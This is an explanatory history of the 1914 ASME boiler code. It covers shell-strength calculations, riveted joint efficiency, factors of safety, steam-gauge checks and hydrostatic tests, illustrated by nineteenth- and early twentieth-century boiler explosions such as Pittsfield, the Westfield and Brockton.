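- P is the allowed working pressure, as gauge pressure in psi.
- TS is the tensile strength stamped on the plate, in psi.
- t is the thickness of the plate in inches, at its minimum.
- E is the joint efficiency, the strength of the seam as a fraction of the strength of the solid plate.
- R is the inside radius of the shell in inches.
- FS is the factor of safety, which was 5 for new boilers.

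A long shell consists of several rings of plate, called courses, and the calculation had to use the weakest one. The boiler's length does not appear in the formula because the force of the steam pushing the shell apart and the amount of plate holding it together both increase in proportion to length. Parsons (1907) derived the formula in much the same way in *Steam-Boilers*, a textbook based on lectures to engineering students. The derivation assumes that the plate is thin compared with the width of the boiler. It also ignores the ends, which must stiffen the shell near them, because nobody knew how far that stiffening extended.

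The formula applies to the seams that run along the boiler, which carry twice as much load per inch as the seams around it. The code therefore allowed the seams around the shell to be half as strong as those along it, or 35 percent as strong where tubes or long stays held at least half the load on the ends.

### How strong is a riveted seam?

Joint efficiency was the hardest term to get right because a riveted seam can fail in several ways. The code's method was to calculate the strength of a short repeating length of the seam for each kind of failure, then divide the lowest result by the strength of the same length of solid plate.

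One of the code's worked examples is a double-riveted butt joint in 3/8-inch plate. The two edges of the shell meet without overlapping, and steel straps 5/16 inch thick cover the join, one on the inside and one on the outside. Each side of the join has two rows of rivets. Rivets in the inner row go through the plate and both straps, so they would have to shear in two places to fail. Rivets in the outer row go through the plate and only the wider strap, so they would shear in one place. The pattern repeats every 4⅞ inches, with one outer rivet and two inner ones in each repeat, all ⅞ inch across.

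| Way the joint could fail | Load needed, pounds |
| --- | --- |
| Plate tears between the outer rivet holes | 82,500 |
| Plate crushes in front of the inner rivets and strap crushes in front of the outer rivet | 88,320 |
| Plate crushes in front of the inner rivets and the outer rivet shears | 88,800 |
| Plate tears between the inner rivet holes and strap crushes in front of the outer rivet | 90,429 |
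| Plate tears between the inner rivet holes and the outer rivet shears | 90,910 |
| All the rivets shear | 132,286 |
| Both straps tear between the inner rivet holes | Not calculated |
| Solid plate, for comparison | 100,547 |

The committee left out the seventh calculation because only the thin straps on some old boilers could fail that way. The first calculation gives the lowest strength of the rest, 82,500, which divided by 100,547 gives an efficiency of 0.82. The seam is about 18 percent weaker than solid plate because the outer holes remove ⅞ inch of metal from every 4⅞ inches.

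The table also shows why a boiler maker could not gain much by buying stronger plate. Steel at 65,000 psi would resist tearing 18 percent better than steel at 55,000 psi, but the joint would then fail by crushing at 88,320 pounds, an improvement of only 7 percent. This calculation uses the code's fixed crushing strength of 95,000 psi, though stronger steel would probably resist crushing a little better too.

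Adding a row of rivets had a larger effect. The code's triple-riveted joint in the same plate has an efficiency of 0.875, because the outer rivets are further apart. The simplest joint in the code is a single-riveted lap seam, in which one plate edge overlaps the other. In quarter-inch plate, its efficiency is only 0.576. The code banned lap seams along the length of shells more than 36 inches across, partly because hidden cracks formed in them.

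The federal steamboat inspectors had used a rule that left out joint efficiency. They multiplied one-sixth of the stamped tensile strength by the plate thickness, divided by the radius, and added 20 percent if the seam was double-riveted with properly drilled holes. Parsons wrote that this was the most common rule in the United States and called it "very defective" because it allowed the same pressure for a badly designed joint as for a good one. The nominal safety factor of 6 applied to solid plate, and the real factor would have been about 3.5 with a seam as weak as the code's single-riveted lap joint.

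### The example boiler

For example, a boiler might measure 60 inches across inside and have 3/8-inch plate stamped 55,000 psi, with the double-riveted joint described above. A one-inch-wide strip of solid plate can hold 55,000 × 0.375, or 20,625 pounds. The seam reduces this to 16,912 pounds. Dividing by the radius of 30 inches gives a calculated bursting pressure of about 564 psi, and dividing that by the safety factor of 5 gives 112.75 psi. The inspector rounds down, so the allowed working pressure is 112 psi.

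A second inspector who read the same stamp and measured the same plate and rivets would get the same answer. He would not need to trust the first inspector's judgment or know what pressure the owner hoped to run at. Thickness would probably be the least certain measurement. The mill could deliver a plate up to 0.01 inch thinner than ordered, and an inspector who found it a full 0.01 inch too thin would allow only 109 psi.

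If the owner sold the boiler and the buyer moved it to another mill, the factor of safety rose to 5.5 and the allowed working pressure fell to 102 psi, unless the boiler met the code's rules for new construction. In that case the factor stayed at 5. The steel was the same after the sale, but the new owner and his inspector knew less about how the boiler had been made and treated. If an old plate had no stamp, the inspector assumed a tensile strength of 55,000 psi for steel and 45,000 psi for wrought iron.

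The Industrial Accident Commission of the State of California proposed a factor of at least 6 for any boiler without ASME's stamp that came into use after its orders took effect. For boilers already in use with butt-strapped seams, it proposed at least 4 after one year and at least 4.5 after five years. The example shell could therefore have had several different limits.

| Rule | Factor of safety | Limit for the example shell |
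| --- | --- | --- |
| 1914 code, new boiler | 5 | 112 psi |
| 1914 code, second-hand and not built to the code | 5.5 | 102 psi |
| California's proposal, newly installed without ASME's stamp | 6 | 93 psi |
| California's proposal, already in use, after one year | 4 | 140 psi |
| California's proposal, already in use, after five years | 4.5 | 125 psi |
| Federal steamboat rule, double-riveted | 6 on the solid plate, plus 20 percent pressure | 137 psi |

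The gap between 93 and 140 psi comes mostly from how California treated boilers already in use, not from the strength of the shell. An owner already running an old boiler at 140 psi could continue for a while, but no owner could raise an old boiler's pressure above the limit for a new one. The state accepted some extra risk to spare owners the cost of immediately replacing a working boiler or lowering its pressure.

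### What the factor of five covered

A new boiler's calculated bursting pressure had to be at least five times its allowed working pressure. Steel stretches permanently once it passes its yield point, which could be as low as half its tensile strength, so permanent stretching could begin at only 2.5 times the working pressure. Parsons thought that a boiler stretched this far had practically failed, and wanted designers to start from the elastic limit, the point up to which steel springs back. He admitted that this was commercially awkward, because many boiler makers used plate whose elastic limit nobody had measured. The mills could have tested for it as easily as for tensile strength.

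Part of the margin was for corrosion. If rust removed a sixteenth of an inch from the example boiler's plates, the calculated safety factor at 112 psi would fall from 5 to about 4.2. If it removed half the thickness, the factor would fall to about 2.5. In the foreword to its 1943 pressure vessel code, ASME wrote that its rules left a margin for deterioration so that a vessel would have a reasonably long, safe life. Inspection was still necessary because continued rusting would eventually use up any margin.

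Hidden flaws were another reason for it. The mill's specimens came from small parts of each plate, so a flaw elsewhere could go unnoticed. Boiler makers could also damage sound plate by punching the rivet holes or bending the steel at the wrong temperature.

The third reason was uneven stress. The formula gives the average pull around the shell, but stress is much higher in some places, such as next to a hole or at the curve where the head meets the shell. Uneven heating adds further stresses that the formula leaves out. ASME (1969) said its boiler rules still did not require these local stresses to be calculated, and instead allowed for them through the safety factor and rules about the shape of parts. By then it had also published separate rules based on detailed stress calculations, which could replace a larger safety factor that it said "really reflected lack of knowledge".

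The committee could not derive the factor of 5 from any of this, because it had no good figures for how deep the worst hidden flaw was likely to be, how fast plates rusted or how high the local stresses rose. The British engineer C. E. Stromeyer recalled that the early builders of iron structures adopted the phrase "factor of safety" to reassure the public, while among themselves it meant "measure of our ignorance". Engineers had long disagreed about the right number. According to Stromeyer, William Fairbairn seems to have favoured seven at one time. Rankine recommended eight for steam, and the Manchester Steam Users' Association thought four was enough for a well-built, carefully examined boiler. Parsons considered the question "open to dispute" and thought three would probably do, given good inspection, careful builders and a calculation based on the joint.

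Some of the disagreement came from measuring different things. The Stanley Institute calculated a factor of safety of about 6 for one shell, using the strength of the solid plate and ignoring the seam. With a joint efficiency of 0.82, the same shell has a factor of about 5. Practice had also become more cautious since the 1852 steamboat act, which let its standard 42-inch boiler carry 110 psi. Based on the code's tensile strength for iron, 45,000 psi, and its single-riveted lap seam, that boiler would have burst at about 309 psi, so its factor was roughly 2.8.

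The best evidence for a safety factor of 5 was that well-maintained boilers with about that margin had mostly held up. This evidence was weaker than a controlled test, because nobody had run large numbers of similar boilers at different factors and counted the explosions. But the parties didn't need to prove that 5 was exactly right to agree on a limit. An insurer who preferred 6 and a boiler maker who would have accepted 4 could both calculate that the example boiler was allowed 112 psi. An owner who wanted a higher pressure had to challenge the code instead of the inspector.

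According to Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder's history of the code's safety factors, reprinted by the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the factor on tensile strength was 5 until the Second World War, when ASME reduced it to 4 to save steel. In the late 1990s ASME began to reduce it to about 3.5, after a research group had reviewed the improvements in boiler making since the 1940s. Manufacturers also had a commercial reason for the change, because most other countries based their limits on yield strength alone, which let manufacturers there use thinner plate. The example shell's allowed pressure of 112 psi would rise to 140 psi at a factor of 4 and 161 psi at 3.5.

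Bernstein and Yoder credited the lower safety factor to better analysis, better ways of finding flaws without damaging the metal, quality control and a long record of satisfactory service. That record does not show that a factor of 5 was too cautious in 1914, because the makers of riveted boilers had few of these advantages. The modern rules also set a second limit, close to what Parsons wanted. The permitted stress can never exceed two-thirds of the steel's specified minimum yield strength, even if the factor on tensile strength would allow more (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2017).

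## How the steam gauge was fitted and checked

The formula allowed the example boiler 112 psi, but its operators could keep to that limit only if their gauge was accurate. The usual type was the Bourdon gauge, which the French engineer Eugène Bourdon patented in Paris in June 1849.

The gauge's working part is a thin metal tube with a flattened cross-section, bent into an arc like a letter C. One end is fixed and open to the boiler, and the other is closed and free to move. Pressure inside the tube pushes its flat sides apart, which straightens the arc. The outer wall of the arc is longer than the inner wall by the angle of the bend times the distance between the walls. The walls hardly change length, so when the distance between them grows, the angle must shrink. If the tube bends through 270 degrees and the pressure widens it by 1 percent, the arc opens by about 2.7 degrees. A link and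 a small toothed wheel turn this slight movement into a wide sweep of the pointer.

The tube's shape alone isn't enough to work out the scale accurately, because the movement also depends on how stiff the metal is. The maker has to apply known pressures and set the dial to match. If the tube's shape or stiffness later changes, the gauge will read wrong, though it may look the same as before.

Older gauges used a column of mercury, which has no spring to weaken. Each psi raises the column by about 2.04 inches, so anyone can check the reading with a ruler. But at 112 psi the column would stand 19 feet high, while a Bourdon gauge for the same pressure fits in a case a few inches across.

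### The Chenango's gauges

Even with a mercury gauge, people could be unsure of the pressure in a boiler. On 15 April 1864 a boiler exploded on the Navy gunboat *Chenango* as it left New York on its first passage to sea. The explosion scalded about 35 men, and 24 of them had died by 19 April. The Library of Congress holds the printed record of the Brooklyn coroner's inquest, *Boiler Explosion of the Martin Boiler on Board the U.S. Double-Ender Chenango* (1864).

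The captain, Scott Fillebrown, had seen 25 psi on the steam gauge when the ship was opposite Governor's Island. He visited the engine room again just before the explosion but could not say what the pressure was. James Sullivan, an engineer who went below straight afterwards, found that the gauges "had been turned back to nothing". A working gauge also falls to zero when its boiler bursts open, so the zero reading was no evidence of the pressure before the explosion, whether or not somebody had tampered with the pointer.

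Henry Mason, who was in charge of the machinery during a 96-hour trial, explained how the engineers set the mercury gauge. They filled it until it overflowed, tied a string to a brass indicator and placed the indicator at zero on the scale.

The witnesses had to estimate the pressure from the wreckage. William Finney, a boiler maker, thought 80 or 90 psi had pulled the plates and braces apart. The coroner asked Miers Coryell, who had superintended the boilers' construction, whether steam above 50 psi would have whistled out of the mercury gauge. Coryell said it would have made a noise and blown out some of the mercury, so missing mercury might have shown that the pressure had passed 50 psi. But he had not seen the gauge since the explosion, and Finney and Mason had not examined it either.

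### How an engineer could check his own gauge

A Bourdon gauge could go wrong without anyone touching it. Hawkins (1903), in *Maxims and Instructions for the Boiler Room*, warned engineers that water trapped in the end of the tube could corrode it and that gauges in cold places could freeze. Steam also had to be kept out of the tube, because heat makes the metal bend more easily and can permanently change the tube's shape.

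Hawkins gave engineers a few ways to check a gauge without a second one. The pointer should return to zero when the engineer shuts off the steam, and the dial should agree with the safety valve when the valve opens at its known pressure. If the dial and valve disagree, either could be wrong, but Hawkins advised engineers to presume the gauge needed correcting.

The zero check can miss a damaged gauge. If too much pressure has stretched the tube, the pointer may rest at 10 with no steam on, but somebody can pull it off its spindle and push it back on at zero. The gauge then passes the check but may still be wrong at 112.

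Hawkins also gave a "ready method" of checking a gauge with a safety valve held shut by a heavy ball on a lever. The engineer set the ball so that the valve opened at half the usual pressure or less, then moved it to twice that distance from the pivot. When the valve next opened, the gauge should read twice the first pressure, "or it is not right."

This works only if the lever and valve weigh nothing. In an example Hawkins worked out a few pages later, a 100-pound ball hangs 45 inches from the pivot and the valve opens at 120 psi. With the ball at half that distance, the valve would open at 63.75 psi, because the weight of the lever and valve still presses down. Doubling 63.75 gives 127.5, so an engineer using the ready method would think a perfect gauge was 7.5 psi low. The method would also pass a gauge that showed half the true pressure across the whole dial, because its readings would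 still double.

### The code's rules for the gauge

An inspector needed another instrument to find the actual pressure, and the 1914 code ensured that he could attach one. Paragraphs 296 to 298 dealt with most of the common faults.

| Fault | Effect on the reading | The code's remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam reaches the tube | Hot metal gives way more easily, so the gauge usually reads high | A siphon that keeps the tube full of water |
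| Rust blocks the pipe or cock | The pointer lags, sticks or reads low | Connections of brass, copper or bronze |
| Someone leaves the cock closed | The pointer no longer follows the boiler | One cock, near the gauge, with a handle that lies along the pipe when open |
| The pressure goes past the end of the scale | The pointer stops and the tube may stretch | A dial marked to at least 1.5 times the allowed working pressure |
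| The tube has weakened or someone has moved the pointer | The gauge is wrong but may look normal | A connection for a test gauge |

A siphon is a loop or coil in the pipe below the gauge. Steam condenses in it, and the trapped water passes on the boiler's pressure while keeping the heat away. If the gauge hangs below the point where its pipe joins the boiler, the water adds 1 psi for every 2.3 feet of drop, so a gauge 7 feet down would read about 3 psi high. The *Chenango*'s testers dealt with the same effect when they filled the boiler with water. They put their gauge at the top, where it was handier, and allowed about 7 psi for the water beneath it. The code's gauge rules did not mention this correction, although a gauge that reads high errs on the safe side.

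The rule for the cock let a fireman see from across the room whether the gauge was connected. The code allowed a cock because nobody could otherwise have changed a faulty gauge while the boiler was under steam. It banned any other means of shutting off the gauge because a fireman might not have been able to see it.

The dial had to reach at least one and a half times the allowed working pressure, which was 168 psi for the example boiler. If it had stopped at 120, the pointer would have looked much the same at 120 psi as at 150. The hydrostatic test of a new boiler was also at one and a half times the allowed working pressure, so the test reading just fitted on a dial with the minimum range. The code let the tester exceed the test pressure by up to 6 percent, to 178 psi, which would have been past the end of that dial.

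Paragraph 298 required a quarter-inch connection with its own valve, to which an inspector could fit a test gauge while the boiler was working, "so that the accuracy of the boiler steam gage can be ascertained". Comparing the two gauges checked the whole path from the boiler to the pointer, including the pipe, the cock and the siphon. But the paragraph did not say where the connection should be. If it branched off the gauge's own pipe beyond a blockage, both gauges would be wrong and the comparison could miss the fault.

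### The Morewood Lake explosion

A boiler explosion at Pittsfield, Massachusetts, four years earlier had shown why it was important to check the whole path. The Morewood Lake Ice Company cut ice in winter and used a second-hand boiler to haul it into the ice houses. US Deadly Events' *1910 — Dec 29, Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company* reprints the local newspapers' reports, including the inquest evidence and the judge's findings.

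Franklin Forbush, the state boiler inspector for the district, examined the boiler on 10 March 1910, after the harvest. He listed changes that the owners had to make before he would certify it for up to 70 psi. One was adding a quarter-inch pipe connection where he specified. It was probably for a test gauge, because the 1914 code required a fitting of the same size for one. Forbush issued the certificate in November or December.

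On 21 December the company's engineer, William Dunn, ordered a new safety valve, apparently without consulting anyone. It was an inch wider than the old one and set to open at 80 psi instead of 70. The supplier tested it at 80 before sending it out.

On Wednesday 28 December, the day before the harvest began, the valve blew off steam while the gauge showed only 35 to 40 psi. According to the owners, Dunn had the gauge taken that day to a shop in town, which tested and passed it. Witnesses at the inquest thought Dunn then blamed the new valve.

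By Thursday morning he was uneasy, and he reportedly told his son that he did not think the boiler was fit to run. William Beers, a witness, said he saw the fireman, George Ward, tighten the screw on the safety valve by four and a half turns on Dunn's orders, and another man supported his account. Tightening the screw compressed the spring, so the valve would open only at a higher pressure. The boiler exploded at about 9:30, killing 17 people, including Dunn and Ward. A mechanical engineer who examined the scene said that all but three of the dead he knew of had gone into the boiler room only to get warm or pass the time. *Sagas of the Shire* (Durwin, 2015) gives the number of injured as 20.

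Judge Charles Burke found that the pressure had been far above the limit because of the screwed-down valve. He thought that rust from the pipe under the gauge had probably clogged its stop cock. This would explain why the gauge passed its shop test but failed on the boiler, since the rust presumably stayed behind in the pipe. It also fits reports that the needle jumped suddenly, because pressure would leak slowly past a partial blockage and then rush through when the rust shifted.

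The valve gives the best measure of the gauge's error. If the valve was still opening at 80 psi on Wednesday, the gauge was 40 to 45 psi low. The pressure on Thursday is much less certain. State inspectors later tested the valve in Boston, and it opened at 225 psi, then at 220 and 200, but the boiler may have burst before it reached those pressures. Edward Miller, professor of steam engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a piece of the shell and found the metal brittle. He would not have run the boiler above 100 psi, and other engineers who saw the wreck called it rotten. Forbush and another inspector also blamed the oversized valve. But even if the boiler was in poor condition, Dunn would have had little reason to tighten the valve if the gauge had read 80.

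Dunn had enough evidence to distrust the gauge. The judge pointed out that he should have known from the sound of the escaping steam alone that the pressure was well above 40 psi. Hawkins's advice about a gauge that disagrees with its valve would have correctly led him to suspect the gauge, but he had already had it tested and been told it was sound. He needed to put a second gauge on the boiler while it was under steam. The judge believed that Dunn had carried out Forbush's orders, so the boiler may have had a connection for a second gauge. No witness in the newspaper reports described anyone using it.

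Dunn also failed to report the trouble to the state inspector, which Burke counted as a breach of the law. A Pittsfield alderman suggested that an engineer might keep quiet because, when one reported a weak boiler, the inspectors gave his name to the owner, who often dismissed him.

Burke recommended that every connection between a gauge and its boiler be made of brass or another metal that does not rust, and the 1914 code contained the same rule. Durwin credits the accident and Burke's ruling with leading the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules to issue stricter regulations later in the year.

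Dunn's mistake was a known one. S. F. Jeter read a paper to the American Boiler Manufacturers Association in March 1912, and Scientific American Supplement printed it that May as *The Causes of Boiler Explosions*. The paper lists careless practices by engineers that had caused explosions, such as screwing down the safety valve to make a faulty gauge show the correct pressure.

### Checking the test gauge

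After the Pittsfield explosion, the gauge belonging to Forbush, the inspector, came under suspicion because he had used it when he approved the boiler. The investigators tested it, then tested it again at an electrical works alongside a gauge belonging to the Pittsfield Electric Company. They also used it with four of the electric company's gauges when they first tried the safety valve. The company's engineer testified that all five agreed, apart from a small variation in one that had a separate water pipe. The electric company had no obvious stake in the outcome, so this was good evidence that Forbush's gauge was not badly wrong.

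Gauges that agree can still all be wrong, for example if they came from one maker whose standard was inaccurate. To rule this out, someone has to compare a gauge with a pressure that does not depend on another gauge.

A mercury column or a dead-weight tester can supply a known pressure for checking the gauge. A dead-weight tester is a small cylinder of oil with a closely fitting piston on top. The operator puts weights on the piston, pumps oil in underneath until the piston floats, and spins it so that friction does not hold it up. The pressure in the oil is then the total weight divided by the area of the piston. If the area is a fifth of a square inch, a total weight of 22.4 pounds gives 112 psi, and a gauge connected to the same oil should read 112.

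The calculated pressure depends only on a weight and a diameter. If the maker measured the diameter 0.1 percent too large, the calculated area would be 0.2 percent too large, and a calculated pressure of 100 psi would be about 0.2 psi too low. A standards laboratory could check both measurements, and the United States had a national one from 1901, when Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards. An owner and an insurer who disagreed about a gauge could therefore trace the dispute back to pounds and inches, units they already used in trade.

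The 1914 code required only the bottom of this chain, the boiler's own gauge and a connection for a test gauge. Its gauge rules did not say how often an inspector should compare the two gauges, how large an error he could accept or how he should check the test gauge, so these points had to be settled in practice. HSB's inspectors were already comparing gauges on their visits, and an insurer that would pay for an explosion had good reason to keep its test gauges accurate. The omissions also made some sense because the code's rules were for building new boilers, and the builder could not control later inspections.

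Railway locomotives came under federal inspection in 1911, and their rules went further. Farm Collector reprinted some of them from a 1929 inspectors' handbook. The gauge had to be where it would stay reasonably cool and the engineman could easily read it. It needed a siphon, as in the 1914 code, and its pipe had to enter the boiler directly. The rules also required cleaning the siphon pipe and its connections at every gauge test, which would have removed rust like that at Pittsfield.

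Locomotive inspectors also had a numerical tolerance for disagreement between gauges. Railways had to test the safety valves under steam at least every three months, and whoever set them had to use two steam gauges, one of them in full view. If the gauges differed by more than 3 psi, both had to be removed for testing and correction before anyone adjusted the valves. Dunn, by contrast, adjusted the valve while the dispute about the gauge was still unresolved.

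A gauge error of 3 psi hardly affects a boiler's margin of safety. If the example boiler's gauge read 3 psi low, the true pressure at the limit would be 115 psi, and the factor of safety would fall from 5 to 4.9. With an error of 45 psi, as at Pittsfield, the true pressure would be 157 psi and the factor would fall to 3.6. A sound new boiler would probably survive that pressure, as long as nobody tightened the safety valve because of the false reading.

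## What a hydrostatic test could and could not show

An accurate gauge measured the steam pressure in a boiler, but not how much pressure the boiler could withstand. The code's formula gave a figure for that, but it assumed sound plate and well-made seams. The most direct check was a hydrostatic test, which put the boiler under more pressure than it would carry in service to see whether it held.

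### Testing a new boiler

ASME's *Report of Boiler Code Committee*, the text of the 1914 code, gives the rules for the test in two short paragraphs. The tester had to remove each safety valve or clamp it shut, because otherwise it would have opened at the working pressure and ended the test. He was not allowed to hold a valve shut by tightening the screw on its spring. A clamp is hard to overlook and doesn't change the valve's setting, but if someone forgot to loosen the screw, the boiler would go into service with a valve that opened at too high a pressure.

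He then filled the boiler with water, let out the air and pumped in a little more water until the pressure reached one and a half times the allowed working pressure. For the example boiler this was 168 psi, and he could go no higher than 178. At that pressure, he looked for leaks at the seams, rivets and tube ends, and for bulging plates. The two paragraphs set no holding time or leakage limit, so two testers could reach the same 168 psi and still disagree about a seam that leaked a few drops.

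Testers used water because a boiler that fails under steam explodes, while cold water hardly expands when the shell tears. Suppose the example boiler holds 200 cubic feet of cold water. At 168 psi, the compressed water and stretched shell store about 3,500 foot-pounds of energy, enough to lift a 200-pound man about 17 feet. Thurston estimated that the same volume of heated water at 60 to 70 psi stores as much energy as 200 pounds of gunpowder. Testers had to let the air out first because a cubic foot of air at 168 psi holds about ten times as much energy as all the cold water and steel.

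The makers of boiler tubes also tested with water, at 1,000 psi for every tube under 5 inches across and 800 psi for the larger ones. While a welded tube was under pressure, a workman struck it near both ends with a two-pound hammer to find out whether the weld would open. A narrow tube carries much less load than a wide shell at the same pressure. At 1,000 psi, the steel in a 3-inch tube with a wall 0.11 inch thick is under a stress of about 13,000 psi, close to the roughly 13,400 psi in the plate of the example boiler at 168 psi.

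### What a pass proved

A boiler that held 168 psi without leaking had no part weak enough to fail at that pressure that day. This ruled out some serious faults, such as a missing row of rivets or a badly undersized brace. Babcock & Wilcox thought the test, properly applied, could reveal faults in a new boiler, but believed that boilers usually weakened later, from uneven heating and corrosion.

A hydrostatic test showed only part of a boiler's safety margin. The example boiler had a calculated bursting pressure of 564 psi, and the test reached only 30 percent of that, so a boiler that had lost two-thirds of its strength could still pass. The test alone proved a factor of safety of only 1.5. Confidence in the full factor of 5 came from the steel tests, the measurements and the formula.

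A higher test pressure would have proved more but could have damaged the boiler. The steel could begin to stretch permanently at a stress of 27,500 psi, half its stamped tensile strength. In the example boiler, the average stress at the seam is about 16,400 psi during the test and would reach 27,500 psi at a test pressure of 282 psi. After a fatal explosion in London, a British parliamentary committee recommended in 1817 that safety valves be set at a third of the test pressure, according to Marten. That rule would mean testing the example boiler at 336 psi and probably stretching its seams. Proving a factor of 5 would require a test pressure of 564 psi, which would burst the boiler.

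Low-pressure boilers for heating buildings had a wider margin between working and test pressure. The code limited them to 15 psi of steam and tested them at 60 psi, four times as much. In a shell 60 inches across with quarter-inch plate, 60 psi stresses the solid plate to only 7,200 psi, about half the stress in the example boiler's plate during its test.

Corrosion was hard to find with a water test alone. Away from the seams, the example boiler needs less than a tenth of an inch of sound plate to hold 168 psi, so rust could remove three-quarters of the plate's thickness and the boiler could still pass. For this reason, HSB complained in Scientific American about laws that required only the water test. An inspector with a hammer could find thin metal that the water test missed, by hearing its dull sound or by breaking through a badly corroded plate.

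HSB sold internal examinations, so it had a reason to criticise an official test that left them out. But it also paid out when boilers it insured exploded, and its practice matched its advice. In February 1869 its inspectors made nearly five internal examinations for every water test. In November 1889, according to *Inspectors' Reports*, they examined 3,552 boilers inside and out and tested 640 with water, or about five and a half examinations for every water test.

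A cold test also could not reproduce the effects of a fire. Thurston explained in *A Manual of Steam-Boilers* (1892) that a plate covered with scale can become red-hot and soft and bulge into the fire. In a worse case, the scale cracks and water suddenly reaches the hot metal, which can tear the plate. In a cold test, the same plate keeps its full strength unless it has already been damaged. An inspector inside the boiler could see the scale and have the owner remove it.

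| Defect | Water test at 1.5 times working pressure | Internal examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking seam or tube end | Usually finds it | May miss it in a dry boiler |
| Missing or broken brace | Finds it only if the boiler gives way or bulges | Usually finds it |
| Plate thinned by rust | Finds it only when very little metal remains | Usually finds it, by eye or hammer |
| Scale or sediment | Misses it | Finds it |
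| Crack hidden under an overlapping plate | Finds it only if it leaks or the plate tears | Usually misses it |

### The Westfield

The boiler of the Staten Island ferry *Westfield* exploded at its slip in New York on Sunday afternoon, 30 July 1871, when the deck above it was crowded with passengers. Blanchard, in *1871 — July 30, Staten Island Ferry Westfield II boiler explosion*, compares the death tolls and estimates 106 to 125 deaths. The federal steamboat inspectors counted 102.

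The boiler was 10 feet across and nine years old, with an allowed pressure of 25 psi. On 15 June, 45 days before the explosion, John Mathews, a federal inspector, had tested it with water at 34 psi, only 1.36 times the allowed pressure. The engineer, Henry Robinson, commonly ran it 2 to 5 psi above the limit, so the test pressure was as little as 13 percent above what the boiler carried in service.

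Two federal inspectors, one from New York and one from Boston, heard more than fifty witnesses and blamed a defective plate on the underside of the boiler. They said nine years of use had made the defect worse. They described it as "in such a position as not to be seen by any internal examination" and thought the usual water test could not have revealed it either. They also held Robinson and the ferry company's superintendent responsible for running the boiler above its limit. They considered Robinson ignorant and reckless, although the New York Times had reported that he had worked for the company for more than a dozen years without an accident.

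Robinson's gauge showed 27 psi a few moments before the explosion. If that was right, the boiler burst at about four-fifths of the pressure it had held in the June test. From the wreckage, the investigators thought the pressure might have reached 35 psi, just above the test pressure, which would make the test look better. They were judging the work of their own service, so the lower figure deserves at least as much weight. According to the newspaper column *English and American Mails*, a coroner's jury found that the boiler was defective when built and worn out by use, and its verdict named Mathews and the railroad company's president.

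With either figure, the certificate of 15 June was a poor guide to the boiler's strength on 30 July. A boiler with a crack or thin spot can pass a test, and the flaw can then grow each time the pressure rises and falls. The test could not show how long the remaining metal would last.

### Cracks inside the lap

HSB worried most about hidden defects in lap seams, where the overlapping plates could conceal them. On 22 November 1897 a four-year-old boiler exploded at the Graves Elevator Works in Rochester, New York, at its usual 90 psi. It killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, an HSB inspector who had come to check the gauges and valves and had been in the room for less than five minutes. American Machinist printed a letter about the explosion from Jeremiah Allen, HSB's president. The mill had tested the plates thoroughly with satisfactory results, the boiler was well made, and nobody had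 seen a leak. HSB's chief inspector blamed a crack under the overlap. Allen doubted that any inspection could have found the crack, short of cutting the boiler to pieces.

HSB had already seen such cracks in a piece of plate cut from the lap seam of a working boiler that its users thought was in good condition. When the examiners broke the plate along the cracks, almost all of the broken surface was black, with a bright spot every two or three inches. The black areas were old cracks, and only the metal at the bright spots still held the seam together. The inner plate hid the cracks from anyone inside the boiler, and a thick covering of asbestos hid the outside of the seam.

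Allen and *The Locomotive* thought the cracks began in the boiler shop. The machine that rolled a plate into a curve could not grip the last five or six inches, so that end stayed nearly straight. Workmen usually hammered it into shape cold, which could strain the steel beyond its elastic limit near the rivet holes. Changes of pressure then slowly extended the damage. HSB recommended bending both ends to the right curve before rolling the rest.

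The shape of a lap seam also strained it. The two plates pull along lines one plate thickness apart, so rising pressure twists the joint and brings those lines closer together. If the example boiler had a lap seam, each inch of it would carry 3,360 pounds at 112 psi. With an offset of 3/8 inch, that load would produce a bending moment of 1,260 inch-pounds, or 630 in each plate. In 3/8-inch plate, this would add about 27,000 psi of stress at the surface, three times the 9,000 psi from the direct pull. The real figure would be lower because the twisting reduces the offset, but it could still bring the steel near its yield point. The bending is worst at the edge of the overlap, on the side where the plates touch, so a crack there would start out of sight.

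### The Grover shoe factory

R. B. Grover & Company made Emerson shoes in a four-story wooden factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) describes the older of the factory's two boilers, which E. Kendall & Sons built in 1891. The boiler was 72 inches across and 17 feet long, with 3/8-inch plates and double-riveted lap seams. An inspector examined it at the maker's shop in October 1891 and tested it with water at 150 psi. It remained under inspection and insurance from then on.

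An HSB inspector went inside the boiler on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. As far as the records and the employees' testimony showed, nobody used it again until Sunday 19 March 1905, when the engineer fired it up so he could shut down the larger one. Shortly before eight the next morning, the smaller boiler tore open along the seam of its rear section. Its rear end landed 42 feet away and the main part flew 211 feet. One wing of the factory collapsed at once with about 200 people in it.

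Fire broke out within minutes. Gas escaped from broken pipes, the floors were oily, and the factory kept naphtha, a flammable solvent. The collapse had also broken the pipes that fed the sprinklers. Fifty-eight people died, many of them trapped alive in the wreckage when the fire reached them. *The Locomotive* counted 117 injured, while other accounts give 150. An engineering study for the inquest estimated that about a quarter as many people would have died if the naphtha had not exploded, so the death toll is a poor measure of how bad the boiler was.

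Inspectors who examined the wreck found a crack in the boiler's lap seam, in the outer plate where it covered the inner one. The other evidence did not fit the usual explanations of low water, excess pressure or a careless engineer. Investigators found the fusible plug intact, though it should have melted if the water had fallen too low. The assistant engineer had seen a safe pressure on the gauge a few minutes before the explosion. David Rockwell, the chief engineer, died in the explosion. His wife recalled that he had been irritable because he had to run the boiler at "a pressure it was unequal to", but the inquest heard no evidence that he had been careless.

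C. E. Roberts, an HSB manager, blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". HSB had approved the boiler less than three months earlier, so it had a strong interest in that being true. At the inquest, two state inspectors and three from insurance companies agreed that no known test could find such a crack. As inspectors, they had some interest in the answer too, but earlier evidence from the Rochester boiler and the cut plate supported them. The district attorney, Asa French, found nobody criminally responsible but put the moral responsibility on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler".

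The inspectors may have gone a little too far in ruling out every test. *The Locomotive* mentions no water test after 1891. The boiler had apparently stood idle since the December examination, so the crack had little chance to grow before March. If the seam could barely hold its working pressure when the engineer fired up the boiler, a test at one and a half times that pressure in December would probably have torn it open without hurting anyone. But the heat of the new fire may have opened the crack further, a strain that a cold test would not have reproduced. *The Locomotive* also accepted only for the sake of argument that the crack existed in December.

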